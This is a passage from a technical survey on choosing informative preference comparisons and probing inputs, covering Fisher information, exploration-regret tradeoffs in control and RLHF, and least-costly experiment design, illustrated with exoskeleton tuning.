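Let $u(x)$ again be the utility of a behaviour, and suppose it is linear in the features, so $u(x) = \theta^\top\varphi(x)$. For two trials $x$ and $x'$, let $z = \varphi(x) - \varphi(x')$ be the difference in their features. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the judge prefers $x$ to $x'$ with probability $p = \sigma(\theta^\top z)$.

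Write $y = 1$ if the judge prefers $x$ and $y = 0$ otherwise. The derivative of the log-probability of the answer with respect to $\theta$ is $(y-p)z$. It shows how strongly the answer pulls the estimate, and in which direction. The average of its square is the Fisher information, a standard measure of how much an observation helps to estimate a parameter. Since the variance of $y$ is $p(1-p)$, one comparison contributes

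$$I = p(1-p)\,zz^\top,$$

and the contributions of successive comparisons add up to the information matrix. *Reviving The Classics* (2025), which applies this formula to choosing comparisons for training language models, concludes that a good pair should have both a large difference in features and an uncertain outcome. If the judge's reliability is $\beta$ rather than 1, the probability becomes $\sigma(\beta\theta^\top z)$ and the information also gains a factor of $\beta^2$.

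Comparing two identical trials adds no information because $z = 0$, even though the judge's answer is completely unpredictable. When one trial has much higher utility than the other, the answer is easy to predict, so the factor $p(1-p)$ is small. It falls from 0.25 when the utilities are equal to 0.045 when they differ by 3 and 0.007 when they differ by 5. Even a comparison between trials of equal utility gives only a quarter of the information from a direct measurement of the utility difference with noise of variance 1.

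When only one feature differs, these two requirements conflict, because a larger difference also makes the answer more predictable. If the true weight is 1, a difference of 1 gives information of 0.20, and a difference of 6 gives 0.09. The most informative difference is about 2.4, which gives 0.44. At that difference, the judge picks the better behaviour 92% of the time.

With several features, the agent can avoid the conflict by trading one against another. Suppose that strength and length both have a weight of 1. A push that is 3 units stronger but 3 units shorter has the same utility as the original, so the answer is uncertain even though the pushes feel very different. The information is 4.5, all of it about the difference between the two weights, so the agent needs a different pair to learn about their sum.

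Each comparison adds information in a single direction, so six unknown weights need at least six comparisons with linearly independent differences. They usually need many more because the answers are noisy. If every behaviour has its own score, comparisons do not reveal the overall level of the scores, so one direction never gains information. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) therefore requires the scores to sum to zero, and the information matrix has to grow only in the remaining directions.

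*Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) derives a more general formula for the information from one choice among $K$ items. The information is the covariance of the items' features, with each item weighted by its probability of being chosen. For two items, this reduces to $p(1-p)zz^\top$. A clearly inferior item adds almost no information because its weight is close to zero, but when the items are gaits, the wearer would still have to walk with the inferior one.

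### An illustration with one unknown setting

The following example is an illustration and doesn't come from an experiment. Suppose that an exoskeleton has one setting $x$, and that the wearer's utility is

$$u(x) = -(x-t)^2,$$

where $t$ is the unknown best setting. The agent tries two settings that are a distance $d$ apart, with their midpoint at $m$, so they are $m + d/2$ and $m - d/2$. The difference in utility is $2d(t-m)$. If $b$ is the sharpness of the judge's choices (the constant $\beta$ above), the probability that the judge prefers the higher setting is

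$$p = \sigma\big(2bd(t-m)\big).$$

The quantity inside $\sigma$ changes by $2bd$ for each unit of $t$, so the information about $t$ is

$$I(t) = 4b^2d^2\,p(1-p).$$

For a balanced pair, whose midpoint is at the optimum, $p(1-p) = 1/4$ and the information is $b^2d^2$. With $b = 1$, the formula gives these values:

| Gap $d$ | Distance of midpoint from optimum | Chance of the likelier answer | Information about $t$ |
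|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.42 |
| 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 2 | 98% | 0.07 |
| 2 | 2 | 99.97% | 0.005 |

The standard error of the estimated optimum is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information, so twenty-five balanced comparisons with a gap of 1 would give a standard error of about 0.2. In the last row, the wearer almost always prefers the setting nearer the optimum, and the agent would need nearly 190 such comparisons to learn as much as from one balanced comparison with a gap of 1.

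A wide gap is therefore an advantage only if the agent already has a roughly correct estimate of the optimum. Once the midpoint is off by 1, the narrower gap gives more information. Widening a balanced pair also moves both settings away from the optimum, so the extra information comes with worse performance for the wearer.

The example assumes that the agent knows how steeply utility falls away from the optimum. Suppose instead that utility is $-c(x-t)^2$ with $c$ unknown. If every pair has its midpoint exactly at $t$, the wearer is equally likely to choose either setting whatever $c$ is, so the answers give no information about $c$. If every pair has the same midpoint $m \neq t$, the answers determine only the product $c(t-m)$. The agent has to vary the midpoint to learn both $c$ and $t$. An experiment designed only to find the best setting may not need to estimate $c$.

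### Uncertain answers and easy questions

An agent might try to avoid lopsided comparisons by choosing the pair whose answer it finds hardest to predict. One popular method, *volume removal*, does roughly this by choosing the question that will remove as much probability as possible from the agent's belief, whichever answer the judge gives.

*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) proves that the best possible question by this criterion is a choice between identical trajectories, although the answer is worthless. With two identical options, every candidate utility function gives each answer a probability of one half. Applying Bayes' rule therefore halves the probability of every candidate, which counts as removing a lot of probability, but rescaling restores exactly the belief the agent had before. The search often stops at a local optimum instead, which may be a better question. Even then, the method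 can choose trajectories that are hard for a person to tell apart, and Bıyık shows examples.

The remedy is to separate the agent's uncertainty from the judge's. *Information gain* is the agent's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the true utility. In the example above, suppose that the optimum is either 1 or $-1$, with equal probability, and the wearer compares settings of 0.75 and $-0.75$. The agent can't predict which the wearer will prefer, but the wearer finds the choice easy and will pick the setting nearer the optimum 95% of the time. One answer therefore raises the probability of the optimum nearer the chosen setting from 50% to 95%. This is about 0.7 bits of information, while a comparison of two identical settings gives zero.

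The formula for Fisher information applies at one assumed value of the unknown utility, so it has to be read with other plausible values in mind. A comparison wastes trials if every plausible utility strongly predicts the same answer, but it is among the best if different plausible utilities confidently predict opposite answers.

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compared the two criteria with simulated users in four tasks and with real people in three, one of which used a physical robot. Each person answered 15 questions of each kind. Questions chosen for information gain led to faster learning in all cases. The advantage could matter even more with real trials, since comparing two nearly identical gaits takes as much walking as comparing any other pair.

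Lopsided comparisons can still be useful if the agent observes more than the choice. According to *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024), the time a person takes to answer gives extra information about the strength of a preference, mainly when the preference is strong. It is less clear that this would help with an exoskeleton, because a wearer can decide while still walking in the second gait.

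### Shorter experiments

Persistent excitation is a demanding condition, and many experiments can do without it. Choosing each input after seeing the previous measurements can shorten an experiment. At each step, Van Waarde's method checks whether the new state adds something that the earlier data lack. If it does, any input will work. If it does not, all the data so far satisfy some linear relation, and the method picks an input that breaks it. The rank of the data rises by one at every step, so an experiment with $n$ state variables and $q$ inputs takes $n + q$ steps, the smallest number possible. With three state variables and two inputs, that means 5 steps instead of the 11 needed for persistent excitation.

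Camlibel, van Waarde and Rapisarda (2024), in *The shortest experiment for linear system identification*, solved a harder version of the problem, in which the experimenter measures only outputs and knows only upper limits on the size of the system. In one of their examples, their method needs 5,850 samples, while persistent excitation would need at least 20,330. The required length depends on the unknown system, so the experimenter learns it only when the stopping rule ends the experiment. In both studies, random inputs would almost certainly have worked as well, so much of the benefit in the 2024 study comes from knowing when to stop.

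An experimenter who must fix all the inputs beforehand has less room to shorten the experiment. *A New Perspective on Willems' Fundamental Lemma* (2025) shows that if a fixed input sequence has to work on every controllable system, persistent excitation is necessary as well as sufficient. A shorter sequence is enough only if the experimenter knows something more about the system.

*Experiment Design for Set-membership Identification* (Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel, 2026) examines which prior knowledge shortens an experiment. For a system with one input and no noise, knowing that each parameter lies within some range does not shorten it, however narrow the range, but knowing that parameters are related can shorten it a great deal. In one example, a spacecraft moves near another in orbit, and only its mass and the radius of the orbit are unknown. Two brief pushes, at the start and end of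 six steps, are enough to find both, whereas a persistently exciting input would need at least 14 steps. In another example, a network contains 1,000 identical subsystems. Because the subsystems share five unknown numbers, the experiment takes 11 samples, while the standard method, which treats the network as a single unknown system, needs at least 6,005,000.

The network example includes a small amount of noise, and the 11 inputs must be strong enough to overcome it. An experimenter may need to limit the system's path for safety, but Shakouri and colleagues leave such limits to future work. For a person in an exoskeleton, a few strong inputs could be worse than many weak ones.

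None of these sample counts applies directly to preferences, because a comparison gives at most one bit rather than a precise measurement of the state. But sharing parameters still helps. If a wearer wants the same assistance on both legs, an agent that uses this fact has half as many weights to learn, and its information matrix needs to grow in half as many directions.

### Learning preferences from responses to payments

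Some research on incentives applies excitation conditions directly to preferences. A planner, such as an electricity company, uses payments or charges to influence agents whose costs it does not know. Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang derived an explicit excitation condition for this problem in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Minimized Regret* (2025). Each agent adjusts its action until the cost of doing slightly more balances the payment, so $\theta^\top\varphi(x) + r = 0$, where $x$ is the agents' joint action and $r$ is the charge per unit of the agent's own action. Each response gives the planner a linear equation for the unknown weights $\theta$.

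If the planner draws its payments from a normal distribution, the expected information from each round provably has a positive lower limit in every direction. The limit depends on the agents' unknown costs, so the planner cannot calculate it beforehand. The planner instead monitors the smallest eigenvalue of the accumulated information matrix and returns to random payments whenever that eigenvalue falls too low.

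The planner in this model measures an action, which is more informative than a comparison. The action is like the setting a wearer chooses by adjusting the exoskeleton with a thumbstick until it feels right. But an action can also be uninformative, as a lopsided comparison is. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) considers agents whose actions have upper and lower limits. If a payment is large enough to push an agent's action to its limit, an even larger payment would produce the same action, so the equation no longer holds. The planner can recognise these cases from the response and leaves them out of its estimate.

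That framework also weakens the excitation condition. The estimates converge to the true weights as long as the smallest eigenvalue grows faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds. The logarithm only doubles between a thousand rounds and a million, so the eigenvalue can grow much more slowly than the number of rounds, and occasional probing is enough. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026) likewise replaces persistent excitation with excitation that diminishes over time.

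*Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a planner who sets payments for agents whose actions change a shared environment, such as countries that pollute the same air. The planner still needs to probe, because payments based only on its best estimate do not guarantee informative data. Adding small random changes to the payments provides that guarantee, even if the changes gradually shrink, because they alter the agents' actions and, through them, the environment.

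Zhang and colleagues also deal with errors in the recorded actions. These errors make the information matrix grow even when the agents repeat the same action, so ordinary least squares gives biased estimates. The planner corrects for this by subtracting the errors' expected contribution in every round, which requires knowing their variance. An inaccurate exoskeleton sensor could mislead an agent in the same way, by recording two different pushes when the wearer had compared two nearly identical ones.

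## How much probing is needed

An agent that never probes still learns something, because acting on its current estimate produces data. Keskin and Zeevi (2017) proved in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* that this accidental learning sometimes never corrects a mistake, even with a single unknown number and unlimited rounds, contrary to what engineers who rely on certainty equivalence expect.

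### Settling on a wrong estimate

In this model, the agent applies a control $x_t$ in round $t$ and measures $\theta x_t$ plus Gaussian noise. It estimates $\theta$ by least squares and then applies the control that would be best if the estimate were correct. In one example, the best control is $\theta - 1$, the true $\theta$ is 2.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 3. The agent starts with a control of 1 and should end up at 1.5. In 20% of 2,000 simulated runs, the estimate settled at 1 instead of 2.5 and was still near 1 after 30,000 rounds.

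An estimate of 1 is a trap because it makes the control zero. The measurement then consists only of noise, least squares gives it no weight, and the estimate stays at 1 in every later round. Keskin and Zeevi call this an *uninformative* fixed point. An estimate has almost no chance of landing on exactly 1, but once it comes close it tends to be drawn in. To see why, let $J_t$ be the sum of the squared controls so far, which measures the information about $\theta$, and let $e_t$ be the difference between the measurement and the agent's prediction. The least-squares update then gives

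$$x_{t+1} = x_t\left(1 + \frac{e_t}{J_t}\right).$$

When the control is small, $e_t$ is nearly all noise and $J_t$ hardly grows. Each round therefore multiplies the control by a random factor that averages about 1. Repeatedly multiplying a number by such factors usually shrinks it. For example, a rise of 50% followed by a fall of 50% leaves 75% of the original. If $J_t$ is 10 in the example, the control typically shrinks by about 5% a round and falls below 1% of its size within 100 rounds. Later controls are so weak that they add almost no information, however long the run continues.

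Keskin and Zeevi prove that, in the long run, either the information grows without limit and the estimate converges to the truth, or the information stays finite and the estimate converges to the uninformative value. The second outcome has a positive probability whenever the true $\theta$ differs from that value. The turn-off phenomenon has a similar cause, but this agent gets stuck even though it is not cautious.

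The same thing can happen to a physician who adjusts a dose. Suppose the physician knows the average response to the standard dose but not how much the response changes with the dose. Giving the standard dose reveals nothing about this, so if the physician's estimate makes the standard dose look best, the physician will keep giving it and the estimate will never change.

The agent can stay trapped even when $\theta$ changes. When Keskin and Zeevi let $\theta$ rise and fall slowly between 2.5 and 4.5, in 20% of the runs the estimate again settled at 1. Learning cannot stop in this way if every possible value of $\theta$ leads to an informative control. The agent can also avoid the trap by discarding old data.

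In a *bandit* problem, an agent repeatedly chooses from a set of options and sees only the result of its choice. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) shows that always choosing the option that looks best succeeds only if the problem is *self-identifiable*, which roughly means that trying a bad option often enough reveals that it is bad. Any reasonable method would succeed in such a problem. Choosing a gait is usually not self-identifiable, because a wearer can walk in the familiar gait a thousand times without discovering that another is better.

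Comparisons make the problem worse. A certainty-equivalent agent uses its best guess for both gaits in a comparison, so the gaits are identical and the answer gives it no information. Learning therefore stops at any estimate, including the first, whereas in the example above it stopped only at an estimate of 1.

### Adding noise that fades

The agent therefore needs some deliberate variation, but each departure from the best guess costs performance. Control theorists have worked out the balance for *linear-quadratic control*, in which the cost is a known quadratic function and the system is linear with unknown matrices $A$ and $B$:

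$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t.$$

For linear systems, $x_t$ is the state, $u_t$ is the input, and $w_t$ is Gaussian noise that the agent cannot influence. Regret is the total cost minus the expected total cost of the best linear controller.

Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, analysed a simple form of probing in which the agent adds Gaussian noise of variance $s^2$ to the certainty-equivalent input. The noise lets the agent distinguish parameters that it could not tell apart under feedback alone.

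After $T$ steps, the error in the estimated parameters is about $1/(s\sqrt{T})$. Mania and colleagues proved that a small error raises the cost per step in proportion to its square, because the cost is flat near its minimum. Wrong estimates therefore cost about $1/(s^2T)$ per step, or $1/s^2$ over the whole run. The added noise costs about $s^2$ per step, or $Ts^2$ in total. Leaving out constants and logarithms, this gives

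$$\text{regret} \approx \frac{1}{s^2} + Ts^2.$$

The sum is lowest when $s^2 = 1/\sqrt{T}$, which makes each term equal to $\sqrt{T}$. With 10,000 steps, the best variance is 0.01 and the regret is about 200. Making the variance a hundred times larger or smaller would raise the regret to about 10,000. An agent that doesn't know how long it will run can let the variance shrink as $t^{-1/2}$ and still achieve regret of order $\sqrt{T}$.

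The flat minimum makes a large difference to this result. An earlier analysis by Dean and colleagues used a *robust* controller, which is designed to work for every system close to the estimate. Their bound on its extra cost was proportional to the error itself rather than to its square. The balance then becomes

$$\text{regret} \approx \frac{\sqrt{T}}{s} + Ts^2,$$

so the variance should shrink only as $t^{-1/3}$, and the regret grows as $T^{2/3}$. Over a million steps, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000 and $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000. The robust agent probes more and still has a worse guarantee. Its advantage comes earlier, when the estimates are poor, because it can tolerate larger errors.

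*Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025) traces the idea of fading noise to a 1986 proof by Chen and Guo that the cost can converge to the optimum if the noise fades at a suitable rate. Sarker and colleagues later found that a sum of sine waves works just as well as random noise and is more robust to dynamics that the model leaves out. A person in an exoskeleton might also tolerate smooth, predictable variation better than random jolts, although none of these studies tested that.

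Because noise is random, some of it explores directions that the agent already knows well. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) instead adds a bonus for actions whose effects are uncertain, and also achieves regret of order $\sqrt{T}$. Targeting uncertain actions may reduce the constant in front of $\sqrt{T}$, but it does not change the rate.

### Why the rate cannot be much better

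*Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (Simchowitz and Foster, 2020) proved that no method can improve on $\sqrt{T}$ in general. The proof relies on systems that feedback makes indistinguishable, like the earlier strong system ($a = 1$, $b = 1$) and weak system ($a = 0.75$, $b = 0.5$) under the rule $u = -0.5x$.

Suppose the cost per step is $0.5x^2 + u^2$ and the noise variance is 1. The best rule is $u = -0.5x$ for the strong system and about $u = -0.28x$ for the weak one. On the weak system, $u = -0.28x$ costs 0.92 per step and $u = -0.5x$ costs 1.00. An agent that always uses $u = -0.5x$ therefore has no regret if the system is strong. If the system is weak, the agent never learns this and keeps losing 0.08 per step.

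To guard against this, the agent has to depart from a rule that may already be perfect. Let $D$ be the sum of its squared departures over $T$ steps. If the rule was perfect, the departures cost about $D$. They are also the only source of information about the difference between the two systems and others like them. The squared error in that direction is therefore about $1/D$, and acting on it for $T$ steps costs about $T/D$ if the system is slightly different. Since

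$$D + \frac{T}{D} \ge 2\sqrt{T},$$

no choice of $D$ keeps both costs small. The full proof compares a system with alternatives that move closer to it as $T$ grows, at a distance proportional to $T^{-1/4}$. It shows that for almost any system and any method, there is a similar system on which the method's regret is at least of order $\sqrt{T}$. Other researchers had conjectured that logarithmic regret might be possible because the cost is so strongly curved.

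Simchowitz and Foster also showed that simple noise achieves the best possible rate, including in how it depends on the system's size. With $q$ inputs and $n$ state variables, the regret grows as $\sqrt{q^2nT}$, so doubling the number of inputs doubles it. Their method re-estimates the system at the start of each period and makes every period twice as long as the last. The noise already in the system is enough to estimate $A + BK$, the combined effect of the system and the current rule $u = Kx$, so added noise is needed only for the combinations of $A$ and $B$ that can't be estimated under this rule.

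The $\sqrt{T}$ limit applies to the hardest cases, and an agent that knows more can do better. If it already knew $a$ in the example, it could work out $b$ from the behaviour under $u = -0.5x$ without probing. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (2026) notes that this kind of knowledge can reduce regret to a power of $\log T$. It also shows that certainty equivalence can reach that rate when the cost function does not penalize some combinations of inputs, even if the agent never identifies every parameter.

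### What the guarantee requires

The $\sqrt{T}$ guarantee of Simchowitz and Foster depends on two conditions. First, the agent must start with a controller that keeps the system stable, because otherwise the state could grow without limit while the agent gathers its first data. Second, the estimates must be fairly accurate before the agent relies on them, so the method begins with a trial period in which the agent uses the initial controller with added noise.

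Mania and colleagues give a simple example of what can go wrong. If the state does not decay by itself and the input has a small effect, the agent may estimate that effect as zero. No input could then stabilise the estimated system, so the agent has no certainty-equivalent controller to apply.

The proofs can require extreme accuracy. In one of Simchowitz and Foster's theorems, the permitted error is $1/(54P^5)$, where $P$ measures the penalty the system incurs even under the best control rule. If $P$ is 2, the error must be below about 0.0006. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so certainty equivalence may work well with much larger errors. But the theorem is little help in deciding when a real device is ready for it.

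An exoskeleton would need a similar starting point, such as a gait the wearer can already use safely. The theory doesn't supply that gait, and it measures only average cost, so a noise variance that is best for regret may still produce an occasional push that is too strong.

Simple noise also works less well in other kinds of problem. Simchowitz and Foster point out that it gives worse rates than $\sqrt{T}$ in many bandit problems, and that in some problems with many states the number of rounds it needs grows exponentially. In linear-quadratic control, the agent can learn everything it needs from small variations around its current rule. But if a wearer likes two very different gaits, trying small variations of one will not reveal that the other is better.

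### The cost of probing with comparisons

The same balance applies to comparisons when utility has a single, smooth peak. Take the earlier example of an exoskeleton with one setting and quadratic utility. Since $t$ now counts rounds, let $x^*$ be the wearer's best setting. For two settings a distance $d$ apart, with their midpoint at $m$, the loss from both trials together is

$$\left(m+\tfrac{d}{2}-x^*\right)^2+\left(m-\tfrac{d}{2}-x^*\right)^2 = 2(m-x^*)^2+\frac{d^2}{2}.$$

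The term $2(m-x^*)^2$ is the loss from a wrong estimate, and $d^2/2$ is the loss from probing. When the midpoint is close to the optimum, one comparison gives about $b^2d^2$ of information, where $b$ is the sharpness of the judge's choices. Both the information and the loss from probing are therefore proportional to $d^2$, as they were to $s^2$ in linear-quadratic control.

Suppose the agent centres each pair on its current estimate and sets the squared gap to $d_t^2 = c/\sqrt{t}$. The sum of $1/\sqrt{t}$ over the first $T$ rounds is about $2\sqrt{T}$, so the information after $t$ rounds is about $2b^2c\sqrt{t}$. The variance of the estimate is one divided by that. The expected loss in round $t$ is then about

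$$\frac{1}{b^2c\sqrt{t}}+\frac{c}{2\sqrt{t}},$$

and the total over $T$ rounds is about

$$\sqrt{T}\left(c+\frac{2}{b^2c}\right).$$

The total loss is lowest at $c=\sqrt{2}/b$, where it equals $2\sqrt{2T}/b$. With $b=1$ and 100 rounds, this is about 28. Over the same 100 rounds, an agent whose prior for $x^*$ has variance 1 would have an expected loss of 200 if it repeated its first guess in both halves of every comparison.

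The best gap shrinks slowly, from about 1.19 at the start to 0.38 by round 100 and 0.12 by round 10,000. Doubling or halving $c$ raises the total loss from 28 to only about 35. But the loss is inversely proportional to $b$, so it doubles when the judge's choices are half as sharp, even if the agent adjusts $c$ correctly.

If the wearer's utility falls away equally in each of $q$ independent settings, and the agent varies them in turn, the same calculation gives a total loss $q$ times as large. For six settings and 100 comparisons, the total is about 170, compared with 1,200 for repeating the first guess.

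These figures are somewhat optimistic because they treat every pair as balanced. Early midpoints may be far from the optimum, and comparisons at those midpoints give less information.

The fading gap may not be the best schedule, either. An agent that knows it has 100 rounds could use a gap of 1 in the first 20 and then repeat its best estimate. By a similar calculation, its total loss would be about 25. The loss would still grow in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$ if the agent chose the length of the initial phase well. But the agent would learn nothing after round 20, so it could not correct a wrong estimate.

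*Regret Analysis for Continuous Dueling Bandit* (Kumagai, 2017) proved a similar rate for a much broader class of problems. The agent compares points in a continuous space, and the function it minimises must be smooth and curve upwards in every direction. Kumagai's method achieves regret of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$, which is the best possible rate apart from the logarithm. Kumagai measures regret by how likely the judge is to prefer the optimum to the behaviours tried. *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (2026) points out that this regret can be converted into lost utility if the judge's choice probabilities respond steeply enough to differences in utility.

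### Greedy training of language models

Several recent proofs seem to contradict this. They show that *greedy sampling*, which uses the current estimate without an exploration bonus, is enough for training language models from preferences. In this training, a model writes two responses to a prompt, a person picks the better one, and an algorithm estimates a reward function from these choices. With greedy sampling, the regret grows only as the logarithm of the number of rounds $T$, far more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$.

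The explanation lies in what the training aims for. It starts from a *reference model*, usually one that developers have already trained to follow instructions. The new model should earn a high reward without moving too far from the reference. The objective is therefore the expected reward minus a penalty, $1/\eta$ times the *KL divergence*, which measures how much the two models' probabilities differ. If $\pi_0(a)$ is the probability of response $a$ under the reference model and $R(a)$ is its reward, the best policy is

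$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,e^{\eta R(a)}.$$

A greedy agent puts its current estimate of $R$ into this formula and samples from the result, so its responses are still random. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, every response keeps a probability between $e^{-\eta}$ and $e^{\eta}$ times its probability under the reference model. With $\eta = 1$, a response that the reference model gives 10% of the time always keeps a probability of at least 3.7%. The agent therefore never completely stops trying any response, and the penalty provides the exploration that added noise provided in linear-quadratic control.

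Their method also gets variation from drawing only one response of each pair from the greedy policy and the other from the reference model. In simulations with six possible responses, greedy sampling learned about as fast as methods with an exploration bonus, although its total regret was slightly higher.

This built-in variation weakens as $\eta$ grows and the penalty becomes less important. The bound by Wu and colleagues contains a factor of $e^{\eta}$. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) removes that bound's dependence on one measure of how complex the possible reward functions are. When the agent observes rewards directly, the new bound contains a factor of $\eta e^{2\eta}$, which is about 7 for $\eta = 1$ and about 110,000 for $\eta = 5$. Wang, Hong and Wang conclude that greedy sampling has a better guarantee than added exploration when the penalty is strong,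 but a worse one when the penalty is weak.

In *Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) avoid the exponential factor, but they have to assume that the agent has an exploration policy whose responses vary in every relevant direction. This assumption puts a positive lower limit on the smallest eigenvalue of the average feature matrix, much as persistent excitation does for successive trials. One response in each pair comes from the greedy policy and the other from the exploration policy, so the method still uses half of its responses for probing.

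These results would be less reassuring if people had to experience every response. The regret compares the agent with a policy that is itself random, so it leaves out the utility lost to that randomness. Suppose an exoskeleton has two gaits with utilities 1 and 0, the reference policy chooses each half of the time, and $\eta = 1$. The best policy under the penalty uses the better gait 73% of the time. An agent that follows it has zero regret by this measure, yet it loses an average of 0.27 in utility per walk compared with always using the better gait.

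Wu and colleagues' measure also leaves out the other walk in each pair. If that walk comes from the reference policy, it adds an average loss of 0.5. The wearer then loses 0.77 per comparison, or 77 over 100 comparisons, and the loss continues at the same rate after the agent has learned everything. Lee and colleagues can extend their result to count both responses under the usual KL penalty, but the benchmark remains random. In the quadratic example with the fading gap, the loss per comparison instead shrinks towards zero.

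*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) proves an even stronger result that concerns only the response the agent ranks highest. It defines *temperature-zero regret* as the reward lost by choosing that response instead of the truly best one, and shows that with greedy training the total regret of this kind stays below a constant, however many rounds follow. The logarithmic regret measures the exact probabilities of the best random policy, and an agent can identify the best response long before it learns those probabilities.

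The proof requires the best response to beat every alternative by at least some fixed amount under every reward function the agent considers possible. A short list of distinct gaits could plausibly meet this condition, but a continuous setting with smoothly varying utility, such as the strength of a push, cannot, because settings very close to the best one are almost as good.

More importantly for physical trials, temperature-zero regret leaves out the responses that the agent samples in order to learn. Kang states this limit. It may matter little for text, but the wearer of an exoskeleton has to walk in each gait the agent samples. An agent could have zero temperature-zero regret from the fifth comparison onwards and still make the wearer walk in the worse gait a quarter of the time.

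## Designing trials that cost the least performance

Fading noise achieves the best possible rate of learning, but it probes every direction equally, including some that don't affect the task. An engineer who knows what a model is for can instead set a limit on how much performance may be lost to the model's errors, work out how precise the estimates must be to stay within it, and look for the experiment that reaches this precision with the least disturbance. Control engineers call this *least costly* or *application-oriented* experiment design.

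Let $\hat\theta$ be the estimate after $N$ measurements, and let $V(\hat\theta)$ be the performance lost when a controller based on $\hat\theta$ runs on the real system. If $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable loss and $\alpha$ the required confidence, the problem takes the form that Annergren, Larsson and colleagues (2015), in *Application-Oriented Input Design in System Identification*, give it:

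$$\text{minimise the cost of the experiment, subject to } P\big(V(\hat\theta)\le\varepsilon\big)\ge\alpha.$$

The cost can be the length of the experiment, the power of the input or the disturbance to normal production.

The probability is hard to calculate, so Annergren and colleagues replace it with a condition on the information matrix $M_N$. Near the true value $\theta$, the loss is about $\tfrac12(\hat\theta-\theta)^\top H(\hat\theta-\theta)$, where the matrix $H$ measures how steeply performance falls in each direction. With plenty of data, the estimate satisfies $(\hat\theta-\theta)^\top M_N(\hat\theta-\theta)\le\chi^2$ with probability $\alpha$. Here $\chi^2$ comes from a standard table and, for 95% confidence, is 3.84 with one unknown parameter and 12.6 with six. Every estimate in that region is good enough if

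$$M_N \succeq \frac{\chi^2}{2\varepsilon}\,H,$$

which means that the information on the left is at least as large as the matrix on the right in every direction. Halving the acceptable loss doubles the information that the experiment must supply. In a direction where $H$ is zero, the experiment need not supply any.

The input $u=-(a/b)x$ brings the noiseless system $x'=ax+bu$ to its target in one step. This best input depends only on the ratio $a/b$, so doubling both numbers leaves it unchanged. In a simulation of this problem by Annergren and colleagues, random noise needed about seven times the input power of the designed signal to estimate the ratio equally well. A constant input is not persistently exciting, but it is the best possible experiment when an engineer needs to know only the total long-run effect of an input, not how that effect is spread over time.

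Annergren and colleagues also tested the method on real water tanks with two pumps. Two numbers were unknown, and both affected only the first pump, so the designed experiment left the second pump at its normal setting. It took 300 samples, and they calculated that random noise of the same total power would have needed 7,244 to give the same assurance. They ran twenty experiments of 300 samples with each kind of input, and the models from random noise lost four times as much performance on average as those from the designed input. But no model of either kind met the target of at most a 1% loss. The calculation had relied on a simplified linear model of the tanks and a rough first estimate, so its 95% confidence did not hold for the real tanks.

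### Predictive control with an information requirement

An engineer who designs the whole input beforehand cannot easily keep a system within its limits, because disturbances may push it towards them. Larsson, Annergren and colleagues (2013), in *Model predictive control with integrated experiment design for output error systems*, therefore add the information requirement to a predictive controller, which makes a new plan at every step. The controller minimises its usual cost, the squared tracking error plus a penalty for changing the input, within limits on the input and output. Its plan must also satisfy

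$$M_{t+h}\succeq\frac{\min(N,\,t+h)}{N}\cdot\frac{\chi^2}{2\varepsilon}\,H,$$

where $h$ is the number of steps in the plan and $M_{t+h}$ is the information collected so far plus what the planned inputs would add. In an experiment of 100 steps with five-step plans, the plan at step 20 has to reach a quarter of the final requirement.

This requirement makes the problem *non-convex*, meaning the average of two acceptable plans may be unacceptable. Information grows with the square of the input. If that square must be at least 4, the controller can apply 2 or $-2$, but their average, zero, gives no information. A search that starts on one side of a gap between acceptable plans may never find a better plan on the other side.

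Larsson and colleagues solve an easier problem in which the square of the input is a separate variable that may be larger than the actual square. The solution can then be, for example, an input of 0 with a "square" of 4, in which case the controller draws its actual input at random with mean 0 and variance 4. As in Rantzer's method, the controller picks the direction of the push at random when neither direction is expected to work better.

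In 500 simulations of two connected water tanks, each with four unknown parameters and 100 samples, the target was an acceptable model with 99% probability. With the information requirement, 98.8% of the models were acceptable, compared with 69.6% from ordinary operation. The requirement also raised the input variance from 0.12 to 0.36 and roughly doubled the output variance, from 0.020 to 0.043. The controller planned the experiment using the true parameters, so these results show what the method can do with ideal planning.

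After step $N$, the requirement stops growing. If the data already satisfy it, the controller can meet it without probing and goes back to minimising its usual cost. *Towards Model Predictive Dual Control* describes another controller that stops disturbing the system once its estimates are good enough. In the simulations in *Optimal Control of Uncertain Systems Using Dual Model Predictive Control (DMPC)*, probing just enough gave better mean-square performance than persistent excitation, which continues even when the estimates are accurate.

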